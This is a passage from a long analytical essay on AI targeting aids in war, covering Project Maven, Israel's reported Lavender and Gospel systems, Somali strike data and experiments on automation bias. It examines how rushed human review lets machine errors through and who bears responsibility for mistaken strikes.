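Many of Maven's uses don't involve choosing targets. Terrill reports that the Marine Corps has replaced its manual system for situation reports with a Maven application. Officials say the platform processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose using similar software to plan ammunition deliveries and to shorten the 72 hours it takes to organise a day's air missions. They think the main obstacle is getting the data, much of which is in spreadsheets held by individual units. Stanley conceded in September that the department was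 good at tactical uses but not yet at connecting its supply chains, which it would need to do in a longer war.

Stanley calls Maven a "single pane of glass" for everyone from a deployed operator to the President. Sharing data this widely stops two headquarters from working with conflicting lists, but it also spreads an error to both, so comparing their lists is less likely to reveal it.

### Why a good test result may not travel

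Developers test an image model on labelled pictures they kept out of its training. The result predicts the model's performance in a war only if the images from that war resemble the test pictures. A model that learned to recognise launchers against desert sand may do worse in forests or snow, or when the adversary uses a different launcher and covers it with netting. In the military exercise Scarlet Dragon, soldiers noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate as the weather changed, and developers worked with them to improve it. Such a decline is easier to notice in an exercise than in a war, because the organisers know where the practice targets are.

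The share of correct boxes can also fall when the model has become no worse. In the earlier example with the high threshold, 80 of about 100 boxes were correct. In a region with 10 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, the same model would flag 8 launchers and about 20 other vehicles, so fewer than three boxes in ten would be correct. The share falls because launchers are rarer there, which is the same base-rate effect as with the missile-warning alarms.

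The Pentagon plans for some of these differences. Stanley's testimony describes regional computing centres that would adapt models to the equipment found in the Pacific or to dialects in intercepted Middle Eastern calls. Defense One (2025) reports that the NGA has also tested a way for troops to build models from their own drone imagery. Local training should help, but each retrained model needs a new test, and troops who have just arrived may have few reliably labelled images to test it with.

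### Who can check the results

Outsiders can't run these tests. Probasco withheld details of Maven because it was in use. She and Mikolic-Torreira write that classification limits what they know about current systems. In April 2026 the Pentagon cited operations security when it declined to explain how it was transferring Maven between offices (DefenseScoop, 2026). CSIS states that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but it gives no error rates to support this.

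Commercial rights add another restriction. According to *Project Maven*, Palantir owns the core platform and the government owns the Maven-specific logic built on it. A government tester can measure the whole system's accuracy without owning the code, but may need the supplier's help to find out why it made an error. Outside researchers have even less access. Some of CSIS's best information came from documents that Palantir has not published.

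Some of this secrecy is justified, because an adversary who knew the detection threshold, or which launchers the models tended to miss, could hide its own launchers more effectively. But the military can keep test results from the public and still show them to independent testers with clearances. The Pentagon has such testers in the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which examines whether weapons and other systems work in realistic conditions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has halved the office's staff, according to Brennan Center for Justice research that SoylentNews cites. He also closed the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose job was to help the military reduce harm to civilians.

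## Approving recommendations faster than they can be checked

Testers can measure a system's accuracy over hundreds of cases. But during an operation, the main check on any one recommendation is the officer who accepts or rejects it, and that officer may have little time to decide.

If 20 reviewers receive 1,000 recommendations in an hour, they have 72 seconds for each. If the same number arrives over a day, they have about 29 minutes for each, assuming all 20 desks are staffed around the clock. If 20 people work a single eight-hour shift instead, they have less than ten minutes for each, or less than five if two people must review every recommendation.

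In 72 seconds, an officer could open the folder on the ammunition depot from the earlier example, look at the lorries and read a short summary. In 29 minutes, the officer could also notice that the photograph was two years old and phone the analyst to ask whether anyone had seen shells there since.

If a thorough check takes half an hour, 20 reviewers can do only 40 an hour. If 1,000 recommendations arrive in an hour, the other 960 must wait, go unused or get a quicker look. The quicker look is tempting because waiting may let a missile launcher escape, and a commander who wants more targets won't want to discard most of the list. An officer still signs every approval, even when the check took only 20 seconds.

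More accurate software can lead to more mistaken strikes if it also produces more recommendations than reviewers can check carefully. Suppose 1,000 recommendations a day contain 100 errors, and a new version halves the error rate but produces 5,000 recommendations. The same reviewers now receive 250 errors a day and have a fifth of the time for each recommendation. If their catch rate falls from a hypothetical 80 percent to 30 percent, the number of errors they approve each day rises from 20 to 175.

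### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The best-known claims about very short reviews concern two systems Israel has used in Gaza. Habsora, or "the Gospel", deals with buildings and other physical objects, and Lavender deals with people. Intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to journalists describe the systems very differently from how the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) describes them.

In April 2024, two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published six intelligence officers' account of Lavender. According to Fortune (2024), the officers said that Lavender rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that its list reached as many as 37,000 names. Fortune noted that the sources were unnamed and their claims unverified. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a listed man went home. According to the report, which the AI Incident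 Database reproduces, the army usually attacked these men at home at night, with their families present.

In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one officer called the human reviewers a "rubber stamp" and said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was male. They did this even though they knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. Checking the target's sex would catch an error only if the system had marked a woman, so it would miss the errors the officers described, in which the system marked men with only a loose connection to a militant group, or none.

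The 10 percent figure comes from officers who said that an intelligence unit had checked a random sample of Lavender's results and found 90 percent of them correct, after which the army approved its extensive use, Ynetnews reports. If the rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake. It may not have held, because a sample measures accuracy under the definition of a militant and the cut-off score in use at the time. If the army later lowered the cut-off to get more names, the share of errors probably rose. There is no published error rate for Israeli analysts working without Lavender, so nobody outside the army can say whether the software did worse.

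At 20 seconds a name, 20 reviewers could get through the whole list in just over ten hours. At half an hour a name, they would need more than 38 days of round-the-clock work.

The Israeli military rejects most of this. In its reply to The Guardian, which published the officers' claims at the same time, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and commanders to weigh each strike's expected military advantage against the harm to civilians. In a longer statement (2024, updated in October 2026), the IDF adds that an authorised intelligence officer must approve each target an analyst identifies, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. The Gospel, first used in an operation in 2021,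 suggests which objects an analyst should research, and analysts may not rely on its suggestion alone.

The two accounts partly concern different things, since the military describes what its procedures require and the officers describe what they did. An analyst could satisfy a rule on paper by glancing at a file for 20 seconds, and neither military statement gives the length of a typical review or an error rate. But the accounts contradict each other on whether Lavender scores people. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares them and says the main question is whether anyone vets a target after the machine's initial screening. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the military's use of AI was more about speed than accuracy, but concedes that outsiders can't fully check the claims without access to the systems.

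### The limits that commanders set

Later reporting focused more on the army's rules. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas attack began, Israel's military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to endanger up to 20 people in each air strike. Kingsley (2024) describes the order in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation for which he and his fellow reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. To show the effect, the newspaper used figures from Airwars, a London organisation that records civilian harm, which had documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people.

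The Washington Times (2024) reports that in April 2024 an army spokesman denied that any strike on a Hamas member with 15 to 20 expected casualties was "automatically approved". The Forward reports that by December the army had told The New York Times that it had changed its rules of engagement, but that its methods had always been lawful. The denial and the admission are compatible, since an order can allow an officer to approve such a strike without making approval automatic.

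The number of civilian deaths an army permits per strike can affect the death toll far more than its targeting software's error rate. Suppose an army bombs 100 homes to kill one suspected militant in each, with a 10 percent error rate and a limit of 20 civilian deaths per strike. Ten strikes would target the wrong person. If every strike reached the limit, 2,000 bystanders would die, most of them in strikes where the software had identified the militant correctly. Halving the error rate would prevent five mistaken strikes and up to 105 deaths, while halving the limit would prevent up to 1,000 deaths. The actual numbers of deaths would be lower because most strikes would kill fewer bystanders than the limit allows.

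An order given on the first day of the war can't have resulted from recommendations that Lavender made afterwards. But the order and the software probably increased each other's effect. Even with permission to bomb junior militants' homes, the army needed their names and addresses, and a list of 37,000 names would have been of little use if a general had to approve each strike. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* reports that the military had lowered its criteria for killing people in their homes, while its systems could produce more targets in a day than its staff could in a year. A Human Rights Watch researcher told the magazine that how the army used the technology depended on human decisions. Brian Merchant, a technology reporter, argued that AI gives armed forces a rationale for violence they already wanted to commit.

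### Somalia before and after Maven

Somalia allows a rough before-and-after comparison. American special forces there received Maven's image-recognition models at Baledogle Airbase in December 2017, according to Manson's book. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars analysis published jointly with The Intercept, compared Airwars' records for the two years on either side of that date. The table's figures come from a summary of that article, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is calculated from them.

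| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The higher tempo of strikes explains much of the rise in civilian deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, or nearly two-thirds. Maven may still have contributed to those deaths by helping to raise the tempo, since its purpose was to find more targets and speed up the targeting cycle.

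The other 19 or so deaths reflect a rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians. Airwars' proportions imply about nine such strikes before December 2017 and 31 or slightly more afterwards. A standard statistical test shows that chance alone would produce a difference in proportions at least this large about one time in four, so the rise is weak evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous. Strikes that harmed civilians killed two or three on average in both periods.

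Looser rules could explain both the tempo and the harm per strike. Before 2017, American forces in Somalia needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed in order to strike. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump relaxed that standard by designating part of the country an "area of active hostilities". His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Shabibi acknowledges that such factors contributed.

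The rules were loosened before Maven arrived, so some of the strikes in the "before" period took place under the looser rules. Splitting that period at the date of the change would help separate the two explanations. If strikes and deaths had already jumped before December 2017, the rules would be the more likely cause. Comparing Somalia with a country where the rules were loosened but Maven wasn't in use would also help. Iraq and Syria wouldn't work, because Maven reached American operations there in the same month. The best evidence would be a record of which strikes used Maven, but the Pentagon rarely discloses that.

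Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that Arab journalists reviewed 884 air operations between 2007 and May 2025 and linked civilian harm to the rules on who may authorise strikes and how much harm they may accept. The journalists also used Airwars' data, so their work isn't an independent check on the Somali figures.

Those figures are uncertain. In early 2020 Airwars had records of 61 events since 2007 in which American forces had allegedly harmed civilians in Somalia. The Intercept (2020) reported that 31 of them had either been confirmed by the US military or rated "fair" by Airwars, meaning that at least two credible sources supported the claim. Hiiraan Online carries a warning, prompted by the 2023 totals, that Airwars' broad criteria may attribute other forces' strikes to the United States. Investigators may also have missed many deaths. Amnesty International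 found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in five strikes in one region, according to The Nation's *Death From Above*. If researchers looked harder after 2017, they would have recorded more deaths even if strikes had become no deadlier. The data also come from more than one organisation, as the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*.

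Manson reports that the detection accuracy of Maven's early models in new terrain and uncertain conditions was below 30 percent, and at times below 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

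Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians. The Somali figures don't support that claim, but they don't refute it either, because Maven could have prevented some mistakes while looser rules caused more of them.

### Who answers for a mistaken strike

Madeleine Elish, an American anthropologist, argued in a 2019 article that accidents involving automated systems often create a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, even if they had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots had to take over suddenly when the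 autopilot disconnected.

An officer with 72 seconds per recommendation could end up in the same position. The officer's name is on the approval, but other people decided how many recommendations to send, how many reviewers to assign and how high a target had to score before it appeared on the screen.

Armed forces generally say that software doesn't change who is responsible. The IDF says that its tools don't change the binding rules and that commanders approve strikes. This view is useful in practice because a commander who could blame the software would have less reason to ask how well it works. It also fits the law, which holds commanders directly responsible for unlawful attacks they order. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can also be liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them.

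But many mistaken strikes aren't crimes. The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, and an officer who honestly believed a recommendation didn't intend to hit a civilian. If the commander honestly believed the officer, both have a defence.

The duty to take precautions is more demanding. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target. Israel and the United States haven't joined the treaty, but the Israeli military says its own procedures require feasible precautions. A commander who chose to approve 1,000 targets an hour would struggle to show that longer checks weren't feasible, at least for targets that could wait.

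In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), legal researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl argues that requiring more time for review could reduce the risk but probably wouldn't remove it, because the developers' assumptions also shape what reviewers believe. A system that looks for threatening behaviour might flag a disabled civilian who walks unusually, and a reviewer who shares the developers' assumptions wouldn't notice the error. She would therefore assign responsibility across the system's whole life, from the decision to buy it to the review of its results. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

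In the known cases, Elish's prediction hasn't clearly come true, because few people have taken any blame. The New York Times found that Israel routinely failed to review civilian harm from its strikes or punish officers. A Pentagon inquiry acknowledged that an April 2018 strike in Somalia had killed a woman and a child but found that the forces had followed standard procedures (The Intercept, carried by the Pulitzer Center, 2023). The strike came four months after Maven arrived, but it isn't publicly known whether Maven played any part in it.

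The clearest case involving Maven occurred near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most of the surveillance was focused on his compound. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. A farm worker named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that his two friends had died and he had lost an arm. The military rejected his claim. After NPR investigated, the military opened a second review but never released the results.

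If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the commander mistakenly judged the people in it to be a threat. Outsiders can't tell how much the alert influenced him, because the military hasn't published what else he knew or how long he had to decide.

### Objecting to a machine's ranking

Accepting a recommendation takes a click, but a reviewer who suspects it is wrong has to write an objection, which someone else must then take time to consider. At 72 seconds per recommendation, a ten-minute objection takes as long as reviewing eight other recommendations, so the reviewer's colleagues must work faster or the queue grows.

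The reviewer also needs to see the reasons for a recommendation. The State Department's analysts could dispute the claim about Iraq's aluminium tubes by comparing them with tubes from known rockets. A reviewer who sees a name with a high score, but not the evidence or how the software weighed it, has no similar basis for disputing it. The reviewer could ask for the underlying intelligence, but according to the officers quoted by Longreads, the army didn't require anyone to examine it.

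Superiors may not take even a well-founded objection seriously if the reviewer lacks credibility or rank. If senior officers have adopted a system because tests found it 90 percent accurate, a lieutenant's doubt about one name looks weak by comparison. Most such doubts may be mistaken. Suppose that among 1,000 recommendations, reviewers question 60 of the 100 wrong ones but also 180 of the 900 correct ones. Three in four of their objections would be mistaken. Superiors might conclude that the reviewers were a nuisance, although taking longer to check those 240 recommendations could prevent 60 mistaken strikes.

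Reviewers may also face more blame for wrongly rejecting a target than for wrongly accepting one. If a reviewer rejects a real militant who then kills soldiers, the reviewer alone overruled the machine, but a reviewer who accepts the wrong man can point to the software, the procedure and the commander who gave the final order. Pressure for results adds to this incentive. An Israeli intelligence officer told the journalists that superiors were "always pressuring us" for more targets, Ynetnews reports. Another said "the machine did it coldly", according to The Conversation. Some officers might see this emotional distance as an advantage, since people who have just lost friends may judge badly, but it can also make a reviewer less likely to stop and object.

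Splitting the work among reviewers also hides patterns. If 20 reviewers divided 1,000 recommendations equally, each would see about 50, including perhaps five errors. If the software often mistook ambulance drivers for militants because militants phoned them, each reviewer might see one such driver and think it was an isolated mistake. Only someone who compared the reviewers' rejected cases would discover that the same mistake kept happening.

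The American artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" had been sceptical of the software at first, but he fell into the habit anyway. Manson told GZERO Media that the process had become so fast that people were losing the ability to cross-check, even though commanders still made the final call. Her account isn't enough to tell how often he was wrong. If nearly all the targets on his screen were valid, accepting nearly all of them was reasonable. To find out whether he would have noticed a bad one, somebody would have had to mix known errors into the recommendations and count how many he rejected.

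## When people follow or reject a machine's advice

Psychologists have put deliberate errors into machine advice since at least the early 1990s. In a 1992 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, pilots in a simulator faced an engine fire with an automated checklist that listed the wrong engine to shut down. Three-quarters followed it, although other cockpit instruments indicated the mistake. Only a quarter made the same error with a traditional checklist, according to Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*.

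People also make the opposite error. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) describe years of research in which people often chose a person's forecasts over an algorithm's better ones. People also judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from another person.

Soldiers could follow bad advice or reject good advice, and the few experiments on military tasks differ on which mistake is more common. The results depend heavily on what participants could see for themselves and on how the researchers counted errors.

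### How much reliance is right

How far an officer should rely on software depends on how accurate each of them is. Suppose an officer working alone identifies 77 percent of aircraft correctly, the software identifies 90 percent correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

- Software right, officer wrong: 0.90 × 0.23 = 0.207
- Officer right, software wrong: 0.10 × 0.77 = 0.077

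The software is therefore right in about 73 percent of disagreements, and the officer should usually accept its advice. If the software were right only half the time overall, it would be right in only 23 percent of disagreements, and the officer should usually keep to their own judgment. Changing one's mind is neither good nor bad in itself, so an experiment that counts only how often people do it can't show whether they trust a machine too much.

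Jovchevski and colleagues add that a mistake counts as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence against the machine. They call the bias weak when people don't look at that evidence, which is a kind of negligence. They call it strong when people look at the evidence and follow the machine anyway, treating the machine as a higher authority than their own observations.

This definition may exclude Lavender, the most notorious example. If Israeli analysts had only seconds to approve each name on its list, they had no chance to check it, so Jovchevski and colleagues would attribute the resulting deaths to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of certainty Israeli commanders had decided to accept. Under both interpretations, the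 main responsibility lies with the people who designed the process, not with the reviewers' psychology.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shapes of the wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to look.

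In most rounds, an adviser then gave an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its answer was right or wrong.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate varied with people's background in AI, meaning their knowledge of it, familiarity with it and experience using it. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background changed their answers 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. They attribute this pattern to beginners' overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI trust it more than people who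 know nothing, until they learn its limits.

The curve includes every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. The fall at the end could therefore mean that knowledgeable people spotted more bad advice or that they ignored more good advice. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the accuracy of responses to AI advice rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased, which favours the first explanation.

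The upper end of the curve is uncertain because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The researchers also didn't teach anyone about AI, so they couldn't observe whether learning more would make a particular person more careful.

People's opinion of their own ability also affected how often they changed their answers. With an AI adviser, those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores. People followed a well-tested human more than a well-tested AI, but they preferred an untested AI to an untested human. Participants who distrusted AI in general paid little attention to whether this one had passed its tests.

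The task may have been too hard for many participants. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53 percent, when guessing would have given 50 percent. People who can barely do a task are sensible to take advice from an extensively tested adviser, so some of what looks like excessive trust was probably reasonable. A soldier who identifies aircraft for a living would have more reason to resist the advice.

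### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The last row of the table gives the practice scores. The other rows cover the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer.

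| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |

The first two rows count the same mistakes but divide them by different totals. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds, or 3.9 percent. But the AI was right in about half of those rounds, so cadets could have followed wrong advice only in the other 258 or so. The 20 mistakes are about 8 percent of those rounds. For the public, 143 mistakes in about 796 rounds with wrong advice is about 18 percent.

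The model estimates are close to these figures. They also adjust for sex, age, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in it, but this makes little difference. The rates are higher mainly because the model uses only rounds with wrong advice. Cadets accepted roughly one wrong answer in twelve, and the public nearly one in five. These are the relevant figures for a commander who wants to know what happens when the software makes a mistake. The cadets' true rate could plausibly be between 4 and 12 percent, because the estimate depends on so few mistakes.

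### Did the cadets really reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected correct advice much more often than they followed wrong advice. Their numbers probably don't support this. By their count, cadets rejected correct advice in 229 rounds, but the AI gave correct advice in only about 258, which would mean cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct answers.

A cadet can reject a correct answer only by keeping a wrong one, but cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, so they were probably right from the start in most of these 258 rounds too. The likely explanation is that participants counted as following advice only if they changed their answer. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would then count as having rejected the AI's advice.

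If the count does include such cases, the 44 and 45 percent figures aren't rates of algorithm aversion, and the similarity between the two groups shows little about it. A proper measure would include only rounds in which the participant was wrong, the AI was right and the participant refused to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

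### Why the cadets did better

The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often is better supported, but the reason for it is unclear. They were much better at the task, and people who can identify an aircraft themselves need advice less. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds without time pressure are only a rough measure of ability.

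Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI helped, but the experiment didn't compare cadets with and without that training. In the same statistical model, neither background in AI nor attitudes towards it predicted who would follow wrong advice, which weakens the explanation that knowledge of AI helped. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), therefore overstates the evidence. Horowitz told the outlet that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now."

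The groups also took the test at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the delay doesn't matter, because identifying an aircraft from its shape requires no knowledge of technology. That argument covers the participants' ability to do the task but not their willingness to trust an AI. Men made up 72 percent of the cadets and 43 percent of the public sample. The public sample came from nine countries, so differences between Americans and other nationalities could account for part of the result.

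The test provides little evidence about decisions under military pressure. It took about 12 minutes, and cadets earned a bonus worth 0.1 percent of their course marks for completing it. A wrong answer harmed nobody, and no superior was waiting for targets. The adviser was a team member, so cadets never had to contradict someone who outranked them. The experiment also couldn't measure missed alerts, the other form of automation bias, because participants who got no advice had no chance to reconsider.

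Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, whether the adviser was human or AI. The public barely distinguished between the two levels of testing. Well-calibrated people should respond as the cadets did if the descriptions are true, but in this experiment the descriptions were no help, because the researchers had made both kinds of adviser equally accurate. An officer may respond the same way when a supplier says its software has passed extensive tests, whether or not those tests resembled the current war.

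### Decisions to shoot and to approve a strike

A 2024 Australian experiment used more realistic scenes. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues gave 81 officer cadets control of a simulated remote gun. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger carrying either a gun or a harmless object, such as a camera, approached or walked past a friendly soldier. Cadets were allowed to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of an image-recognition system, and the labels could be right or wrong.

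The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether cadets chose correctly. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes, partly because the instructions had warned them that labels might be wrong. The experiment was also so small that it could have missed a moderate effect.

The cadets trusted their own eyes, and their results suggest that ignoring a machine can be as dangerous to civilians as obeying it. For the sharper clips in one series, the published estimates, read as an ordinary logit model, imply that cadets decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29 percent of the time when the stranger had a camera. The wrong decision in the camera clips was to shoot. These cadets badly needed help telling a camera from a rifle, but even correct labels didn't measurably improve their decisions.

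Holbrook and colleagues got a very different result in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Civilian participants briefly saw images with symbols that marked enemies or civilians, then had to decide whether to fire at one of the images shown without its symbol. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When the robot disagreed, most participants reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell substantially.

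People may rely more on a machine when they can't check its advice, which would explain the difference between these results. The Australian cadets could see the stranger for up to 20 seconds. Holbrook's participants had to remember a symbol that had already disappeared, so they had little to check the robot's opinion against. An officer who approves a strike on a distant building may be closer to the position of Holbrook's participants, especially when the evidence is in a compartment that the officer can't access.

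*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports the experiment closest to real targeting, which involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a system used in war. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, the experiment found algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and the aversion was strongest when a strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage.

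Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, describes what is evidently the same study in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). He conducted it with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave them more detail about that information.

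This is the best evidence so far that serving personnel don't automatically defer to a targeting system. But being more cautious towards software than towards intelligence officers is a mistake only if the software is at least as reliable as they are. Participants who hesitated to kill many civilians on a machine's recommendation may have been right.

The effect of extra detail is unclear too. The abstract links explanations to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations, but a detailed explanation can make a bad recommendation more persuasive. Researchers could separate the two effects by attaching detailed explanations to recommendations they know are wrong and counting how many people approve them.

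A reader who summarised the paper in a comment on Schneier's post wrote that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If that summary is accurate, a reviewer could decide differently after an attack on their own side, even with the same software and evidence.

### What officers say and what planners produce

Paul Lushenko's *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025) reports an experiment in the American military that measured trust in AI rather than mistakes. In its conjoint design, participants judged imaginary options whose features varied at random, which let researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. Kahn and colleagues cite this study and an earlier one of cadets as evidence that some military participants trust AI in theory but are conservative about how armed forces should use and oversee it.

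Such attitudes may influence which systems officers are willing to adopt, but they are a weaker guide to what an officer does with the three-hundredth recommendation of a shift, as the once sceptical artillery targeter found.

In US Air Force trials in 2025, air-battle crews and software drew up plans for the same simulated situations, so the Air Force could compare plans made with and without AI. Officials reported that the software produced more plans in seconds than crews produced in many minutes. After one of the early trials, a general cautioned that some of the software's plans weren't viable.

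These trials help show how good the advice is, which is essential for judging whether people rely on it too much. But speed and the number of plans don't show whether a crew would notice a bad plan. A fuller trial would record how many unworkable plans crews accepted and how many good ones they rejected.

### When people are more likely to follow

Experiments outside the armed forces suggest why automation bias might be worse in daily use than in a short test. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A person who has seen 200 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to check the next one closely.

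The aircraft experiments could hardly produce that habit, because participants saw only ten aircraft and the AI was wrong about half the time. If a targeting system were wrong once in 50 recommendations, a reviewer might approve dozens before meeting an error. The 8 percent rate at West Point may therefore be too low for such a reviewer, though it may be too high for one with more time and better evidence than the cadets had.

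Jovchevski and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that people show more bias when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports their analysis. They also show more bias when the system doesn't indicate its confidence in each case. A screen that displays "strike this building" would therefore be riskier than one that shows the evidence and its age.

Experience only partly protects people from a machine's errors. In a 2023 study of mammograms, wrong AI recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, though the least experienced were the most likely to follow them. But a 1998 study found that experienced pilots were more likely to miss a problem when the automation gave no alert. A colonel might spot a bad recommendation that a lieutenant would accept, but overlook a target that the software didn't flag.

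### Patriot and Aegis

Armed forces have used highly automated air defences for decades, and their experience provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. The US Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can both track incoming aircraft and missiles, classify them and pick out the most threatening. In their most automatic modes, both can fire unless a person stops them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn and colleagues, compares how the two services used these similar systems.

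During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and blamed a chain of human and technical failures. It concluded that the system's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software didn't suit the mission.

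Army guidance from 2002 had made automatic engagement the default. This made sense against ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to decide. But Iraq's air force did not fly during the invasion, so almost every aircraft a Patriot crew saw was friendly. With so few hostile aircraft, even a low misclassification rate could make most alarms false, as with the missile warnings of 1979 and 1980.

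Training made it harder for crews to catch the errors because it emphasised repetitive drills over judgement. Patriot's reported success in the 1991 Gulf War had added to their confidence. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, so it identified a threat and a person then confirmed the engagement. A researcher later remarked that a semi-automatic system becomes fully automatic in practice when its crew is poorly trained.

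Jovchevski and colleagues write that the crews followed the system's classifications even though they had noticed that some displays were wrong. This resembles the strong form of automation bias, but the crews also feared an incoming missile and had only moments to act on their doubts.

The Navy relied more on people. The table summarises the differences that Kahn and colleagues describe.

| | Army practice with Patriot | Navy practice with Aegis |
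|---|---|---|
| Normal use | Guidance made automatic engagement the default | Sailors could still identify contacts themselves in automatic modes |
| Identification | Crews tended to accept the system's classification | Several qualified officers and sailors took part |
| Training | Repetitive drills, with emphasis on fast reactions | Manuals warned that identification equipment could fail |
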